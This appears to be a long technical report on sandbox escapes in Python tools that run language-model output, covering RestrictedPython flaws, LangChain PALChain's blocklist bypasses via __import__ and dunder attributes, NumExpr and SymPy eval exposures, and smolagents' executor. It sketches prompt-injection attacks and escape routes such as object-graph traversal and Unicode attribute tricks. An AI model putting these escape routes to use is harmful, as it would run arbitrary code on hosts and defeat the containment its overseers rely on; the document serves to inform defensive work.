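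These fixes have not reached every user. Debian's *Information on source package restrictedpython* lists the copy in Debian 12, a beta of version 4.0, as vulnerable to five of the six vulnerabilities. Debian 13 has version 8.0 and lacks the two fixes from 2026.

**Generator frames.** A generator is a function that produces values one at a time and pauses in between. While it is paused, Python keeps its stack frame, which code can reach through an attribute of the generator. Xiao explains in *CVE-2023-37271* that the naming rule did not block this attribute or the useful ones on the frame, because none of them start with an underscore. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37271 Detail*, an attacker could walk up the stack past the point where the host had started the restricted code. Participants in the 2013 challenge had escaped from pysandbox in much the same way, starting from a traceback instead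 of a generator. RestrictedPython's maintainers fixed the flaw by forbidding certain attributes by name. The guard therefore contains a blocklist, which has to cover every dangerous attribute that doesn't start with an underscore.

**String formatting.** Guards can also fail because Python never calls them. Ronacher (2016) gave an early warning about Python's `format` method, after it turned out to offer a way around the sandbox in Jinja2, a text-template library. A format string marks where values belong, and it can also request an attribute or item of a value. RestrictedPython treats the format string as ordinary text, so it finds no attribute access to rewrite. Python does the lookup during formatting, using its normal functions instead of the guarded ones.

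The maintainers knew about this early on. Howitz (2017) blocked the method in *Security fix deny using `format` method of str/unicode*, citing Ronacher's article. Six years later, NVD's *CVE-2023-41039 Detail* still described all known versions as vulnerable. It lists `format` and the related `format_map`, which code could reach through a string or the string class, and `string.Formatter`, a customisable version in the standard library. F-strings, a newer formatting syntax, avoid the problem because Python parses the expressions inside them as code, which RestrictedPython can rewrite.

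The 2024 flaw in RestrictedPython combined the `string` module with an attribute of error objects. When a program looks up an attribute that an object does not have, Python raises an `AttributeError`. Since Python 3.10, the error's `obj` attribute has held a reference to that object. RestrictedPython's maintainers had reviewed the list of changes in Python 3.10 and found nothing that required action. Until they released a fix, applications that did not need the `string` module could remove it.

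The `Formatter` flaw, published in September 2026, affected host programs whose own settings made the `string` module or its `Formatter` available. Some of `Formatter`'s methods look up attributes without calling the guard, and they can return the object they find, which is more useful to an attacker than a text description of it. According to GCVE's record, restricted code could then open files or run code. The developers of django-moo, a server for text-based games that players can program, removed `string` from their permitted modules for this reason. According to django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, the flaw gave code access to the application's whole database layer.

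**Exception groups.** Python 3.11 introduced a way to raise several errors at once and handle them with `except*`. RestrictedPython began allowing the new syntax in November 2022, but code could use it to trigger a type confusion bug in CPython, in which the interpreter treats one type of object as another. RestrictedPython's guards can't protect against this kind of interpreter bug, even if the guards themselves are correct. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-gmj9-h825-chq2* (2025), says the bug should be fixed in Python itself. In the meantime, they removed support for `except*`, which they thought was probably useless in restricted code.

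**Replacing the guards.** The rewritten code looks up each guard by name, so RestrictedPython must stop restricted code from reusing those names. It checked the names of function parameters but missed positional-only parameters, which callers must pass by position instead of by name. Restricted code could name such a parameter after a guard and pass in its own function. This bypassed the host's access policy, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026), and could lead to arbitrary code execution if the host also handled objects from the restricted code unsafely.

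### The host program's part

According to its documentation, RestrictedPython provides "the raw material for restricted execution". The host program supplies the policy, and a mistake in that policy can undo the compiler's work. *Security issue* (Howitz, 2017) records that the project first shipped a default `_getattr_` in September 2017, as a security fix. A documentation example about printing still sets `_getattr_` to Python's own `getattr`, which performs no security check, so a developer who copied that line into an application would have no working attribute guard.

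The choice of modules matters just as much. RestrictedPython rewrites the untrusted program but not the libraries it imports, whereas `rexec` loaded fresh copies of Python modules inside the restricted environment. Agenta, a platform for building and managing language-model applications, used RestrictedPython to run evaluation code written by its users. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952*, Agenta's developers had wrongly put the numerical library numpy on the allowlist, which let code escape the sandbox. Agenta version 0.48.1 fixed the flaw.

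The damage from an escape also depends on who can submit code. According to Zope's announcement of a fix for one of these flaws, an attacker would first need permission to add or edit objects containing code. Zope's access system therefore keeps most visitors from submitting any code for the guards to check. An agent that answers questions from the public has no such barrier against prompt injection.

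## LangChain's PALChain and its blocklist

PALChain is part of LangChain, an open-source agent framework that had more than 81,000 stars on GitHub by May 2024, according to Palo Alto Networks. It solves word problems by running Python that a language model writes. The first version ran whatever the model wrote. In 2023 LangChain's developers added a syntax-tree filter much simpler than RestrictedPython's. By February 2024 the filter had failed twice, both times because the developers had left a well-known Python feature off its blocklist.

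### From a question to an answer

LangChain's documentation demonstrates Gao and colleagues' method with a question about pets. Jan has three times as many pets as Marcia, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Cindy has four. How many do they have in total? PALChain puts the question into a prepared prompt, and the model replies with a Python function. With shorter variable names, the function looks like this:

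```python
def solution():
    cindy = 4
    marcia = cindy + 2
    jan = marcia * 3
    return cindy + marcia + jan
```

PALChain appends `print(solution())` to the program, runs it and returns the output, which here is 28. LangChain also supplies a prompt for questions about coloured objects, such as booklets and sunglasses on a desk. For those, the model stores its answer in a variable called `answer`, which PALChain prints.

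In the first version, nothing stood between the model's reply and Python's `exec` function.

### One flaw with four identifiers

A GitHub user reported the problem publicly in issue 5872. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a blog post from July 2023, repeats the kind of prompt involved. The prompt has the model import the operating-system module and list the server's files before doing the sum, as does the attack that Palo Alto Networks later demonstrated.

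*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) followed an automatic alert about a project that used LangChain. The post raises the concern that a model might do damage by mistake, but calls prompt injection "way worse", since any visitor to a site that exposed PALChain could run commands on the site's server. It also mentions a similar flaw in LLMMathChain, a LangChain component for arithmetic.

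The PALChain flaw has at least four CVE identifiers. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) is dated 3 July, and Tenable's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) is dated 6 July. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) and *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) followed in August. The descriptions differ slightly. For instance, one attributes the flaw to the PALChain "parameter", and another names the two functions that load the prompts. But all four records cite the same bug report or the same code changes, so a count of identifiers would include this flaw four times.

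GitLab and Tenable both give the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. The score is based on an attacker being able to reach the chain over a network, without an account or help from a victim. Those conditions hold for a public homework site, but the score overstates the danger to a researcher who runs PALChain on a fixed set of questions.

### The validator

LangChain's developers responded with a class called `PALValidation`, which checks the model's code before PALChain runs it. Two settings control the security checks. `allow_imports` determines whether the code may contain import statements, and `allow_command_exec` whether it may call certain functions that run code or commands. Both are false by default. The function from the pets question goes through the following steps:

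1. **Parsing.** PALChain passes the code to Python's parser. If the model has replied with an ordinary sentence or with broken code, PALChain raises an error and runs nothing. The pets function parses correctly, into a tree with a single function definition at the top.
2. **Finding the solution.** For a maths question, the top level of the tree must contain a function called `solution`. This makes sure that the line PALChain adds later has a function to call, and has no bearing on security. The pets function has the right name.
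3. **Checking for imports.** The validator goes through the whole tree, including the insides of functions, and raises an error if it finds an import statement. The pets function has none.
4. **Checking calls.** The validator compares the name in each function call with a blocklist. In the first version this had four names, `system`, `exec`, `execfile` and `eval`. The pets function only adds and multiplies, so there is no call to check.
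5. **Running the code.** PALChain adds the `print` line and runs the program, by default for no more than ten seconds. One of the developers' tests gives it an endless loop and expects the answer "Execution timed out".

The prompt from the bug report now fails at the third step, because the model's code begins with an import statement.

One of the four names, `execfile`, is a Python 2 function that runs the code in a file. Python 3 removed it. `system` is a function in the `os` module that runs a command on the machine. Palo Alto Networks point out that code needs to import the module before it can call `system`, so the ban on imports should already have prevented this. Listing `system` as well added a second barrier in case the import ban failed.

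The validator compares names without working out which functions they refer to. PALChain would refuse a program that defined and called a harmless helper function named `system`, but it lets through a dangerous function whose name is missing from the list. The list covers only running code and commands, so it doesn't stop a program from reading or writing files.

The check also had a smaller bug. When it refused a call written with a dot, such as `os.system`, the code that wrote the error message looked for a part of the syntax tree that dotted calls don't have. This would have produced the wrong error message but still stopped the program. According to LangChain's *Commit Graph*, a log of code changes, contributor Kwanghoon Choi fixed the bug in October 2023.

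Before the developers adopted the filter, people had raised concerns that it would not completely fix the vulnerability. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* agreed, but welcomed the filter as a first layer of defence while LangChain worked towards a proper sandbox. That was a reasonable view of a temporary measure, but the filter is still there.

### A separate package and a warning

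Soon after adding the filter, the developers moved PALChain from the main LangChain package to `langchain-experimental`, a separate library for research and experiments. That autumn they added other components that run generated code, including LLMBashChain, which runs shell commands, and agents that analyse tables by writing Python. The main package no longer included PALChain, but PALChain still ran code in the same way for developers who installed the experimental package.

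Gruevski (2023), who worked on LangChain, then added a security notice to PALChain's source code in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*. Gruevski wrote on 29 August that the code PALChain generates needs "a specially sandboxed environment". According to the notice, the filter "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and does not replace a sandbox. Developers should not use PALChain on untrusted input or with elevated permissions, the notice says, and should consult their security team before using it. This rules out a homework site that takes questions from the public, although PALChain seems designed to answer such questions.

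Gruevski explained that LangChain would not supply the sandbox itself because restricting Python is notoriously hard and a proper sandbox has to be outside LangChain's Python process. Users of the package were therefore responsible for setting one up.

The same set of changes covered CPAL, a related method whose implementation also generates SQL queries. Gruevski advised developers to run these queries through a database account that has only the permissions the chain needs. The database will then reject a model's command to delete a table. In an earlier change to another LangChain component, Gruevski had argued that limited permissions are easier to set up correctly than any rule LangChain could add. Python has no equivalent system of accounts and permissions inside a process.

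LangChain's developers had already concluded that the filter was no substitute for a sandbox when Palo Alto Networks contacted them on 1 September about a way past it. Gruevski's notice came three days before that message. On 2 September a warning appeared on the experimental package's page in the Python package index, and Palo Alto Networks present it as a response to their findings.

### The first bypass, `__import__`

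Palo Alto Networks had found that the filter blocked import statements but not the built-in function `__import__`, which also loads modules. The import check missed `__import__` because it appears in the syntax tree as an ordinary function call, and the call check allowed it because it was not one of the four blocked names.

The researchers used the function to load `subprocess`, a standard module for starting other programs. The blocklist did not include that module's functions either, so the second barrier also failed.

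`rexec` did not have this gap, because its replacement for `__import__` also controlled import statements. PALChain's validator checks the source without running it, so its developers had to list each form of import separately.

This flaw became CVE-2023-44467. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) attributes it to "import in Python code", which the filter supposedly did not prohibit. That wording is misleading, because the filter blocked import statements and missed only the import function.

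A contributor, Haozhe, wrote the fix and described it in LangChain's log as "adding one more keyword into the filtering list". Palo Alto Networks describes the same change more broadly, as an expansion to cover additional functions and methods. The list in a later version of the code supports Haozhe's description, since it contains only the original four names and `__import__`.

While the flaw was still open, another contributor added a different defence to the experimental package, a small language model that tries to recognise malicious prompts. Developers could put it in front of a chain, where it would raise an error if a user told the main model to forget its instructions. Before the end of the year, Oleksandr Yaremchuk replaced this small model, which he called "quite outdated", with one that covered newer attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

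### The second bypass, dunder attributes

Even with five function names on the blocklist, the filter did not check which attributes a program read. Code could still traverse the object graph from an empty tuple without an import statement or a call to any of the five functions.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) names eight attributes that the filter failed to prohibit:

- `__base__` and `__subclasses__` are the steps up and down the class hierarchy in Batchelder's demonstration. `__bases__` and `__mro__` also lead upwards.
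- `__globals__` and `__builtins__` give access to the names that other code can use, including functions the restricted program was not supposed to have.
- `__getattribute__` looks up an attribute by a name given as a string.
- `__import__` is the function from the first bypass. The previous fix had refused direct calls to it, but not code that read it as an attribute.

Batchelder had published that demonstration twelve years before this advisory, and the manual for `rexec` covered `__import__`. The developers could have found both gaps by reading about earlier attempts to restrict Python.

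DanisJiang, the contributor credited with the fix in LangChain's *Commit Graph*, described it as a change to "block some ways" of running arbitrary code. The fix added a second blocklist, for attributes. The validator now checks every attribute written with a dot, whether or not the program calls it, and raises an error if the name is on this list. The walk from the empty tuple can still reach `__class__` but fails at `__base__`.

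The developers have since had to extend the filter again. The current source refuses calls to six functions and access to nine attributes. The sixth function is `compile`, which pysandbox blocked by default in 2013 but PALChain's developers blocked only after the second bypass. The ninth attribute, `__code__`, holds a function's compiled instructions. GitLab's advisory doesn't mention `compile` or `__code__`.

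These additions made the filter stricter, but it still cannot see a name that a program assembles while it runs.

### Which versions have the fixes

Vulnerability databases disagree about which versions fixed these flaws, in large part because LangChain and `langchain-experimental` number their versions separately. LangChain's changelog settles most of the disagreements.

| Identifier | What the code could use | Response | First version with the fix |
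|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | Any Python code | A ban on imports and four function names | `langchain` 0.0.236 |
| CVE-2023-44467 | The `__import__` function | A fifth function name | `langchain-experimental` 0.0.24 |
| CVE-2024-27444 | Dunder attributes | A second list, for attributes | `langchain-experimental` 0.0.52 |

For the original flaw, Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package* (2023) recommends version 0.0.236, while GitLab gives 0.0.247. GitLab's record cites an extra change, listed in the log as "remove code" just after version 0.0.246. Snyk therefore seems to count the filter as the fix, while GitLab seems to count PALChain's removal from the main package. Given what happened to the filter, GitLab's version is the safer choice.

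The records for the first bypass are worse. GitLab's description mentions LangChain 0.0.306, but its list of affected versions stops at `langchain-experimental` 0.0.14, and in May 2026 the page still listed no solution. Safety's *PyPI* (2023) gives 0.0.24 as the version to install. In the log, the fix falls between LangChain 0.0.305 and 0.0.306, and a separate entry pairs LangChain 0.0.322 with experimental version 0.0.34. Counting back one experimental version for each release in the log matches 0.0.306 to 0.0.24, so Safety is right. A scanner that relied on GitLab's range would not flag versions 0.0.15 to 0.0.23, which all lacked the fix.

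In the log, the fix for the second bypass comes immediately after the release of `langchain-experimental` 0.0.51. This agrees with GitLab, which gives 0.0.52 as the fixed version and adds that the package was part of LangChain before 0.1.8. *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, applies 0.1.8 to the experimental package itself, so it marks versions that already had the fix as vulnerable. That mistake is less harmful than GitLab's because it causes a false alarm instead of hiding a flaw.

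### Opting in, and PALChain in 2026

After the second bypass, Yurtsev added a setting called `allow_dangerous_code` in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*. The setting is false by default, and PALChain now won't start unless a developer changes it to true. The error message includes an instruction to read the security notice first. Yurtsev added the same requirement to agents that analyse tables with pandas, Spark and Xorbits, because users might not realise that these agents run Python in the background.

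The opt-in setting is a better safeguard than a notice in the source code, which many developers would never open, because it protects people who would otherwise have used PALChain without knowing the risk. Once a developer has opted in, though, the setting doesn't limit what the model's code can do, and the filter is still the only check inside LangChain.

LangChain's developers say that filter was never adequate protection against a capable attacker, so a bypass is to be expected. But the vulnerability databases record each bypass as a critical vulnerability, with a score of 9.8. Both positions are defensible. The notice is clear enough, but a class with "validation" in its name can lead people to rely on it, and the developers treated the first bypass as a vulnerability when they fixed it.

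In 2026 PALChain is still part of `langchain-experimental`, with its filter, notice and opt-in setting, but the main project no longer supports it. Supermodel's *_load_pal_chain()* reproduces a function that once loaded saved copies of PALChain, from `langchain_classic`, the package for LangChain's older components. The function now only raises an error, with the message that the code has moved to the experimental package and is "not appropriate for production usage".

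The Python package index's advisory database gained an entry for the second bypass on 29 June 2026, more than two years after the fix (OSV, *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution*, 2026). Installing the fixed version closes only the routes that the advisory names. LangChain's reference page for the component, *pal_chain*, describes it without qualification as "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" and links to the original bug report from 2023.

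## Maths tools that pass a model's answer to eval

PALChain needs a Python interpreter because it runs whole programs. LangChain's calculators for language models also used one, although a calculator doesn't need it. LLMMathChain, which does arithmetic, first ran the model's answer with `exec` and later passed it to the NumExpr library. LLMSymbolicMathChain, which does algebra and calculus, passed the model's answer to the SymPy library. Both libraries gave the text to `eval`, which is easy to miss in a maths library.

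### LLMMathChain and exec

LangChain's LLMMathChain takes a question in words, such as the price of 12 tickets at 8.50 each, and has the model write the calculation. Originally, the model wrote Python and LangChain ran it with `exec`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), this let attackers run arbitrary code through prompt injection in every LangChain version up to 0.0.131.

INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. The class was a general Python interpreter with a maths prompt and no filter to bypass, although its name suggests a calculator.

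When LangChain's developers moved the chain to NumExpr, the model had to write a single formula instead of a program, but the chain could still execute Python code. The description of the class in LangChain's source code, "executes python code to do math", was therefore still accurate for the NumExpr version.

### How NumExpr reads a formula

David Cooke wrote NumExpr in the late 2000s to speed up calculations on NumPy arrays, which are large blocks of numbers. Its `evaluate` function takes a string such as `2*a + 3*b` and calculates the result for every element of the arrays `a` and `b`. NumExpr's user guide lists the supported arithmetic and comparison operators and functions such as `sin`, `sqrt` and `log`. A developer who read that list could reasonably conclude that NumExpr accepted nothing else.

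The list describes what NumExpr can calculate, but `evaluate` would run much more than that. NumExpr's source code from before the fix shows how it handled `2*a + 3*b`:

1. It used Python's `compile` function to turn the string into Python instructions, and collected the names `a` and `b`.
2. It created a placeholder object for each name. These objects redefine multiplication and addition, so multiplying 2 by the placeholder for `a` produces a record of the operation instead of a number.
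3. It ran the instructions with `eval`, using the placeholders as the variables. The result was a tree of recorded operations.
4. It translated the tree into instructions for its own fast calculating engine, which processed the actual arrays.

This let Cooke use Python's parser instead of writing one, but it also meant that `evaluate` accepted any Python expression. NumExpr raised an error if `eval` returned anything other than a placeholder or a constant, but by then the expression had already run.

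The placeholders gave some accidental protection. If a formula tried to call `open`, NumExpr treated the name as a variable and used a placeholder instead of Python's function. But a formula could still traverse the object graph from an empty tuple, which can be written without using a name.

### Ten years of questions about user input

Before the fix, the documentation for `evaluate` did not mention `eval` or untrusted input, although people had been asking about this for years. On Stack Overflow, user744629 asked in *numexpr malicious attack safety* whether NumExpr was safe for text from users of a web application. Nobody answered, but in August 2013 a commenter linked to Batchelder's article on `eval` and added that SymPy might be vulnerable too.

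*Document that it's not safe to use evaluate() with user inputs* (Dobatymo, 2018) gave the NumExpr project an expression that crashed Python, and also linked to Batchelder. Robert McLeod, then NumExpr's maintainer, replied, "We don't call eval, we call compile", and suggested reporting a bug in Python. The next day, Dobatymo posted an error report that showed the line where NumExpr called `eval`. If the maintainer could overlook that line, LangChain's developers could easily have missed it too.

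corgeman (2023), in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input*, raised the matter again on 7 July 2023, with an expression that ran a command on the machine. This time McLeod agreed to a warning and decided to add a filter too. He had noticed that developers were using NumExpr "more and more" to handle text from users. In his view it had never been meant for this, and it was a poor tool for the job anyway. NumExpr is fast on large arrays, but ordinary Python is more efficient for a single sum, which is what a calculator for a language model usually has to do.

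### The string check

McLeod first considered searching the formula for words such as `import`, `lambda` and `eval`, but decided to ban characters instead. The check in version 2.8.5 rejected any formula that contained a semicolon, a colon, an opening square bracket or a double underscore. Banning colons stops an attacker from writing a `lambda`, which defines a small function inside an expression, and banning square brackets stops them from picking an item from a list, such as the list of classes that `__subclasses__` returns.

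The full stop was harder to ban, because it appears in decimal numbers as well as before attribute names. NumExpr's users also need two attributes of complex numbers, `.real` and `.imag`. McLeod therefore banned a full stop followed by any letter except "r" or "i", which also allowed every other attribute starting with one of those letters.

On 7 August, soon after the release, the user jan-kubena reported a way around this rule. Python accepts certain Unicode characters in names and converts them to ordinary letters. Kubena wrote the first letter of an attribute as a small raised character. The check did not count it as a letter, but Python converted it to one and called the method. The demonstration only counted the 1s in the binary form of the number 4, and Kubena did not claim to have run a harmful command. Kubena suggested allowing `real` and `imag` by name instead of banning letters.

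The version of the check in NumExpr's later source code does this. It removes all spaces from the formula and then looks for three things:

- a semicolon, a colon or an opening square bracket;
- a name with double underscores at both ends;
- a full stop followed by anything other than `real`, `imag` or the digits of a number.

If its check finds anything forbidden, NumExpr raises an error before calling `eval`. The attribute check is now an allowlist with two entries, which makes it much stricter than PALChain's list of forbidden names. The rest of the check is still a blocklist, and a formula that passes still goes to `eval`.

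### Broken sums and an off switch

Most of the later corrections loosened the check, because it had been rejecting legitimate formulas. pandas, a widely used library for tables of data, uses NumExpr to search them. It converts a column name like "Mass (kg)" to a variable name containing a double underscore, so NumExpr 2.8.5 rejected searches of that column. The check also prevented one user from dividing a variable called `a__b` by 2.

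McLeod meant version 2.8.6 to reject only names with double underscores at both ends, but it still blocked some others, and a pandas test still failed. NumExpr's *ANN*, which announced the release, also mentions a fix for scientific notation, but Matt Newville, who writes software for analysing X-ray data, found that 2.8.6 still rejected `4.0e-9*x`. Francesc Alted, a former maintainer who had stepped in to help, released version 2.8.7 on 26 September to correct both problems. In *ANN*, Alted (2023) hoped that the check would now be "much more robust". According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, some complex numbers, such as `1.5j`, did not work until 2.8.8, and version 2.9.0 fixed "more sanitizer issues".

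McLeod said he had tried to write a complete allowlist but found it much harder to express as a text search. Others in the discussion proposed using Python's own parser. McLeod had done that in an unfinished version 3.0, but adapting it to the old code was a large job, and he was maintaining NumExpr unpaid in his spare time.

To help projects that trusted their own formulas, McLeod added a way to turn the check off. A developer can do this for one call, or for the whole program with the environment variable `NUMEXPR_SANITIZE`. The second option is risky in a program that uses both pandas and a language-model calculator, because turning the check off to fix a pandas query also turns it off for the calculator, unless the calculator's code explicitly enables it.

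NumExpr's documentation has only partly improved. The description of `evaluate` in the source code now warns that it calls `eval`, which is "potentially dangerous on unsanitized inputs". The user guide for version 2.14.1, released well after the fix, still has no such warning. It presents the newer `validate` function as a way to check an expression, but doesn't mention that `validate` also calls `eval`.

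### What LangChain changed

The vulnerability became CVE-2023-39631 on 1 September 2023, after NumExpr 2.8.5 was released. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version and adds only that NumExpr is an optional dependency, so people who never used the calculator did not have to install it. For those who did use it, the protection came from NumExpr's string check, so someone who updated LangChain but kept NumExpr 2.8.4 could still be passing the model's answer to an unfiltered `eval`.

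Vulnerability databases list different LangChain versions as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists only 0.0.245, the version in the original report, while OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) lists all versions before 0.0.308. OSV's range is safer to use because nothing suggests that the problem was confined to a single release.

Security scanners flagged NumExpr too, including version 2.8.6 with its improved check. Michael Tiemann, whose software builds were failing as a result, objected that LangChain was the vulnerable program and that NumExpr merely exposed a feature of Python. LangChain was responsible for passing on text that strangers could influence, but NumExpr made that mistake very easy by silently running formulas as Python.

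LangChain's developers later deprecated LLMMathChain but kept it in the package for older components. The Chinese version of LangChain's migration guide, *从 LLMMathChain 迁移*, recommends giving the model a calculator as a tool, and lists fewer parsing errors and support for streaming among the advantages. The new calculator still uses NumExpr.

### SymPy and LLMSymbolicMathChain

On 5 October 2023, about five weeks after the NumExpr advisory, LangChain added a second calculator with the same weakness, LLMSymbolicMathChain. It works with formulas that contain unknowns. In LangChain's *LLM Symbolic Math*, a user asks for the derivative of sin(x)·exp(x) and gets exp(x)·sin(x) + exp(x)·cos(x). NumExpr can't do this because it needs a value for every variable.

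The chain used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic maths. The model wrote a formula as text, and SymPy's `sympify` function converted it to a SymPy object. `sympify` uses `eval` for this conversion, so according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) an attacker could run arbitrary code through it. A developer might expect danger only later, when a program calculates something. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) gives this flaw a score of 9.8 as well.

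Both records list versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of `langchain-experimental` as affected, but that range probably starts too late. The records date the chain to October 2023, when the package's version numbers still began with 0.0, so those early releases may also be vulnerable.

After the advisory, LangChain's source code for the chain included a setting called `allow_dangerous_requests`. It has no default, so a developer has to set it before using the chain. Like PALChain's opt-in, the setting does not limit what a formula can do.

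### A calculator without eval

For ordinary arithmetic, a developer can write a parser that accepts only numbers and a few operators. Three rules are enough:

```text
expression = term, then any number of: + term, or - term
term       = factor, then any number of: * factor, or / factor
factor     = a number, or - factor, or ( expression )
```

Each rule becomes a small function in the calculator. Given `7 + 2 * (10 - 4)`, the calculator works as follows:

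1. It splits the text into nine pieces: the four numbers, the three operators and the two parentheses. A letter or any other unlisted character causes an error.
2. It starts reading an expression. The first term is 7, and the plus sign means that another term follows.
3. The second term starts with 2. After the multiplication sign, the calculator needs a factor and finds an opening parenthesis, so it reads a new expression up to the closing one.
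4. Inside the parentheses it reads 10 and 4 and subtracts, which gives 6.
5. It multiplies 2 by 6 to complete the second term, and adds 7. The answer is 19.

The calculator doesn't need `eval` because it never treats the model's answer as Python. Its developer has written the code for all four operations, and the answer only determines which of them run and on what numbers. The usual escape starts with an empty tuple, but `()` is an error here because the third rule requires an expression after an opening parenthesis. There is no rule for attributes or function calls, so the developer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones.

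Mistakes in such a parser also tend to do less damage. In the NumExpr discussion, a user called smorken posted a stricter parser to check formulas before they reached NumExpr. Newville tried it on `4.0e-9`, which it wrongly rejected, as NumExpr had. That was annoying but harmless, and smorken soon fixed it. But the parser passed the formulas it approved to NumExpr, so approving a dangerous one by mistake could still have let it reach `eval`.

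Newville thought that nobody should write a parser for Python expressions when Python already supplies one. A developer can follow this advice safely by having Python parse the expression into a syntax tree without running it, then calculating the result from the tree. The calculator must reject every kind of node except constants and the allowed operators, and it must check that each constant is a number, since Python uses the same kind of node for text.

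Neither version stops someone from submitting an enormous calculation. If the developer adds exponentiation, for example, the short formula `9**9**9` evaluates to a whole number with more than 369 million digits. The calculator therefore needs limits on the length of a formula, the depth of its parentheses and the size of its numbers.

### What the small grammar gives up

This calculator has no variables, square roots, comparisons or arrays, so it could not replace NumExpr for scientists. Unlike LLMSymbolicMathChain, it cannot differentiate a formula or solve an equation, and it cannot run the program for PALChain's question about pets. It would be enough for the ticket question and for much of what people use a calculator for. The developer can add functions such as `sqrt` with a fixed table that maps each permitted name to one piece of code, provided that the code accepts and returns only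 numbers.

More capable evaluators have had escapes even without `eval`. simpleeval, a Python library for evaluating expressions, lets a host program supply objects as variables. Wiz's *CVE-2026-32640* (2026) describes how an attacker could follow those objects' attributes to Python's operating-system module. The maintainers released a fix in March 2026. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that an attacker could run commands on the host through expr-eval, a maths parser for JavaScript, by defining new functions for the parser to call.

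Newville had recommended his own library, asteval, as a replacement for `eval` in NumExpr. Asteval evaluates the syntax tree itself and supports much more of Python than NumExpr does, including loops and NumPy functions. It relies partly on a blocklist of attributes, which according to its documentation "cannot be guaranteed to be complete". GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* lists a flaw that let an expression read and write the host program's memory in the default configuration with NumPy installed. The expression needed only asteval's ordinary features, with no import or dunder attribute.

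## The local executor in smolagents

By default, Hugging Face's agent library smolagents runs model-written code in a restricted interpreter called `LocalPythonExecutor`. Like asteval, it evaluates the syntax tree directly instead of calling `eval` or `exec`. The developers have repeatedly added rules since early 2025, but researchers have kept finding ways around them. In 2026 the developers stopped describing the executor as suitable for untrusted code.

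### Two lines of code, step by step

The demonstration on the project's page in the Python package index, PyPI's *smolagents*, asks an agent how many seconds a leopard at full speed would need to cross the Pont des Arts, a footbridge in Paris. The agent has a web search tool, so it can look up the length of the bridge and the speed of a leopard. It might then write this code, with the length in metres and the speed in metres per second:

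```python
length = 155
seconds = round(length / 16, 1)
```

The executor handles the two lines as follows:

1. It has Python's parser turn the text into a syntax tree, which contains two assignment nodes.
2. It takes the first assignment and evaluates the right-hand side, the constant 155. It stores this value under the name `length` in its own table of variables.
3. In the second assignment, the right-hand side is a function call. The executor looks up the name `round` and finds it among the functions it permits. It would not find `open` there, so code that tried to open a file this way would fail at this step.
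4. It evaluates the arguments. The first is a division, so it looks up `length`, divides 155 by 16 and gets 9.6875. The second is the constant 1, the number of decimal places.
5. It calls Python's own `round` function with these two values and gets back 9.7. Since version 1.17.0, it also checks what the function has returned. A number is harmless, but a forbidden module would cause an error.
6. It stores 9.7 under the name `seconds`.

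The executor keeps its variables between runs, so the agent's next piece of code can use a variable, such as `seconds`, that earlier code defined. Anything the code prints goes into the agent's memory, and the model reads it before writing the next step. The agent stops when its code calls a tool named `final_answer`.

In step 5, the executor calls an ordinary Python function and can inspect only the result. This makes no difference for `round`, but some built-in functions call other functions, and one of the flaws described below depended on the executor not inspecting those calls.

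### Imports, functions and limits

According to NCC Group, code in the executor can import 11 standard modules by default, including `math`, `datetime`, `random` and `re`, which searches text. A developer can permit more with the `additional_authorized_imports` setting.

In the Hugging Face guide for version 1.13, importing the operating-system module fails with an error message that lists the permitted modules, so the model can try again with one of those. The executor also checks modules that code reaches through an attribute. In the guide's example, it permits the `random` module but refuses access to the operating-system module through `random._os`.

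Besides the permitted built-ins, the model's code can call the agent's tools and any functions that the developer adds. The executor restricts the code that calls a tool but not the code inside the tool. A web search tool, for example, can use the network even though the model's code can't import a networking library.

Other rules limit how much the code can do. In the guide's demonstration, the executor stops an endless `while` loop after 1,000,000 passes. A third-party wrapper for the executor, hosted on Hugging Face, lists the limit for all operations as 10 million. Later versions of the executor also limit running time, to 30 seconds by default according to the Hugging Face reference page for version 1.26.0, and cap printed output at 50,000 characters. The time limit covers slow operations that add very little to the operation count, such as a single call to sort an enormous list.

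The guide gives an example of harmful code that stays within the limits. If a developer has permitted the image library Pillow, code can save 10,000 pictures and fill the disk. As printed, the example would overwrite the same file 10,000 times, because the file name string lacks the `f` prefix that would make Python insert a new number each time. An attacker would only need to add the prefix to make it work.

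### Origins and early changes

Before smolagents, Hugging Face offered agents in its main library, Transformers. A change to the Transformers documentation, which the code-hosting site GitLink reproduces in *Add streaming, various fixes (#30838)*, describes a default set of tools that includes a Python interpreter for model-written code. The tool was called `PythonInterpreterTool`, and smolagents has a tool with the same name. The local executor therefore probably descends from the interpreter in Transformers Agents, although a shared name is not proof. Hugging Face's guide says that the developers "re-built" the interpreter "from the ground up", but the comparison there is with the standard Python interpreter, so they could still have reused their own earlier code.

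The release notes in Safety's *Smolagents* list changes to the executor's rules in early 2025. In version 1.10.0, Albert Villanova del Moral, one of the library's developers, made the executor check whether an evaluation returned one of Python's built-ins or a dangerous module. Version 1.11.0 applied the security check to all evaluations. According to a Hugging Face post about the new checks, numbers, strings and lists could pass, while `os.system`, `subprocess`, `exec` and `shutil` could not, but local Python execution is still "NEVER 100% safe".

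At this stage the executor still relied heavily on blocklists, and the notes for 1.11.0 show how easily these go wrong. Villanova del Moral corrected a typo in the list of dangerous functions, where a misspelt entry fails to block the function it was meant to. He also fixed the check for `os.system`, which is probably the first function a filter's author would think to block.

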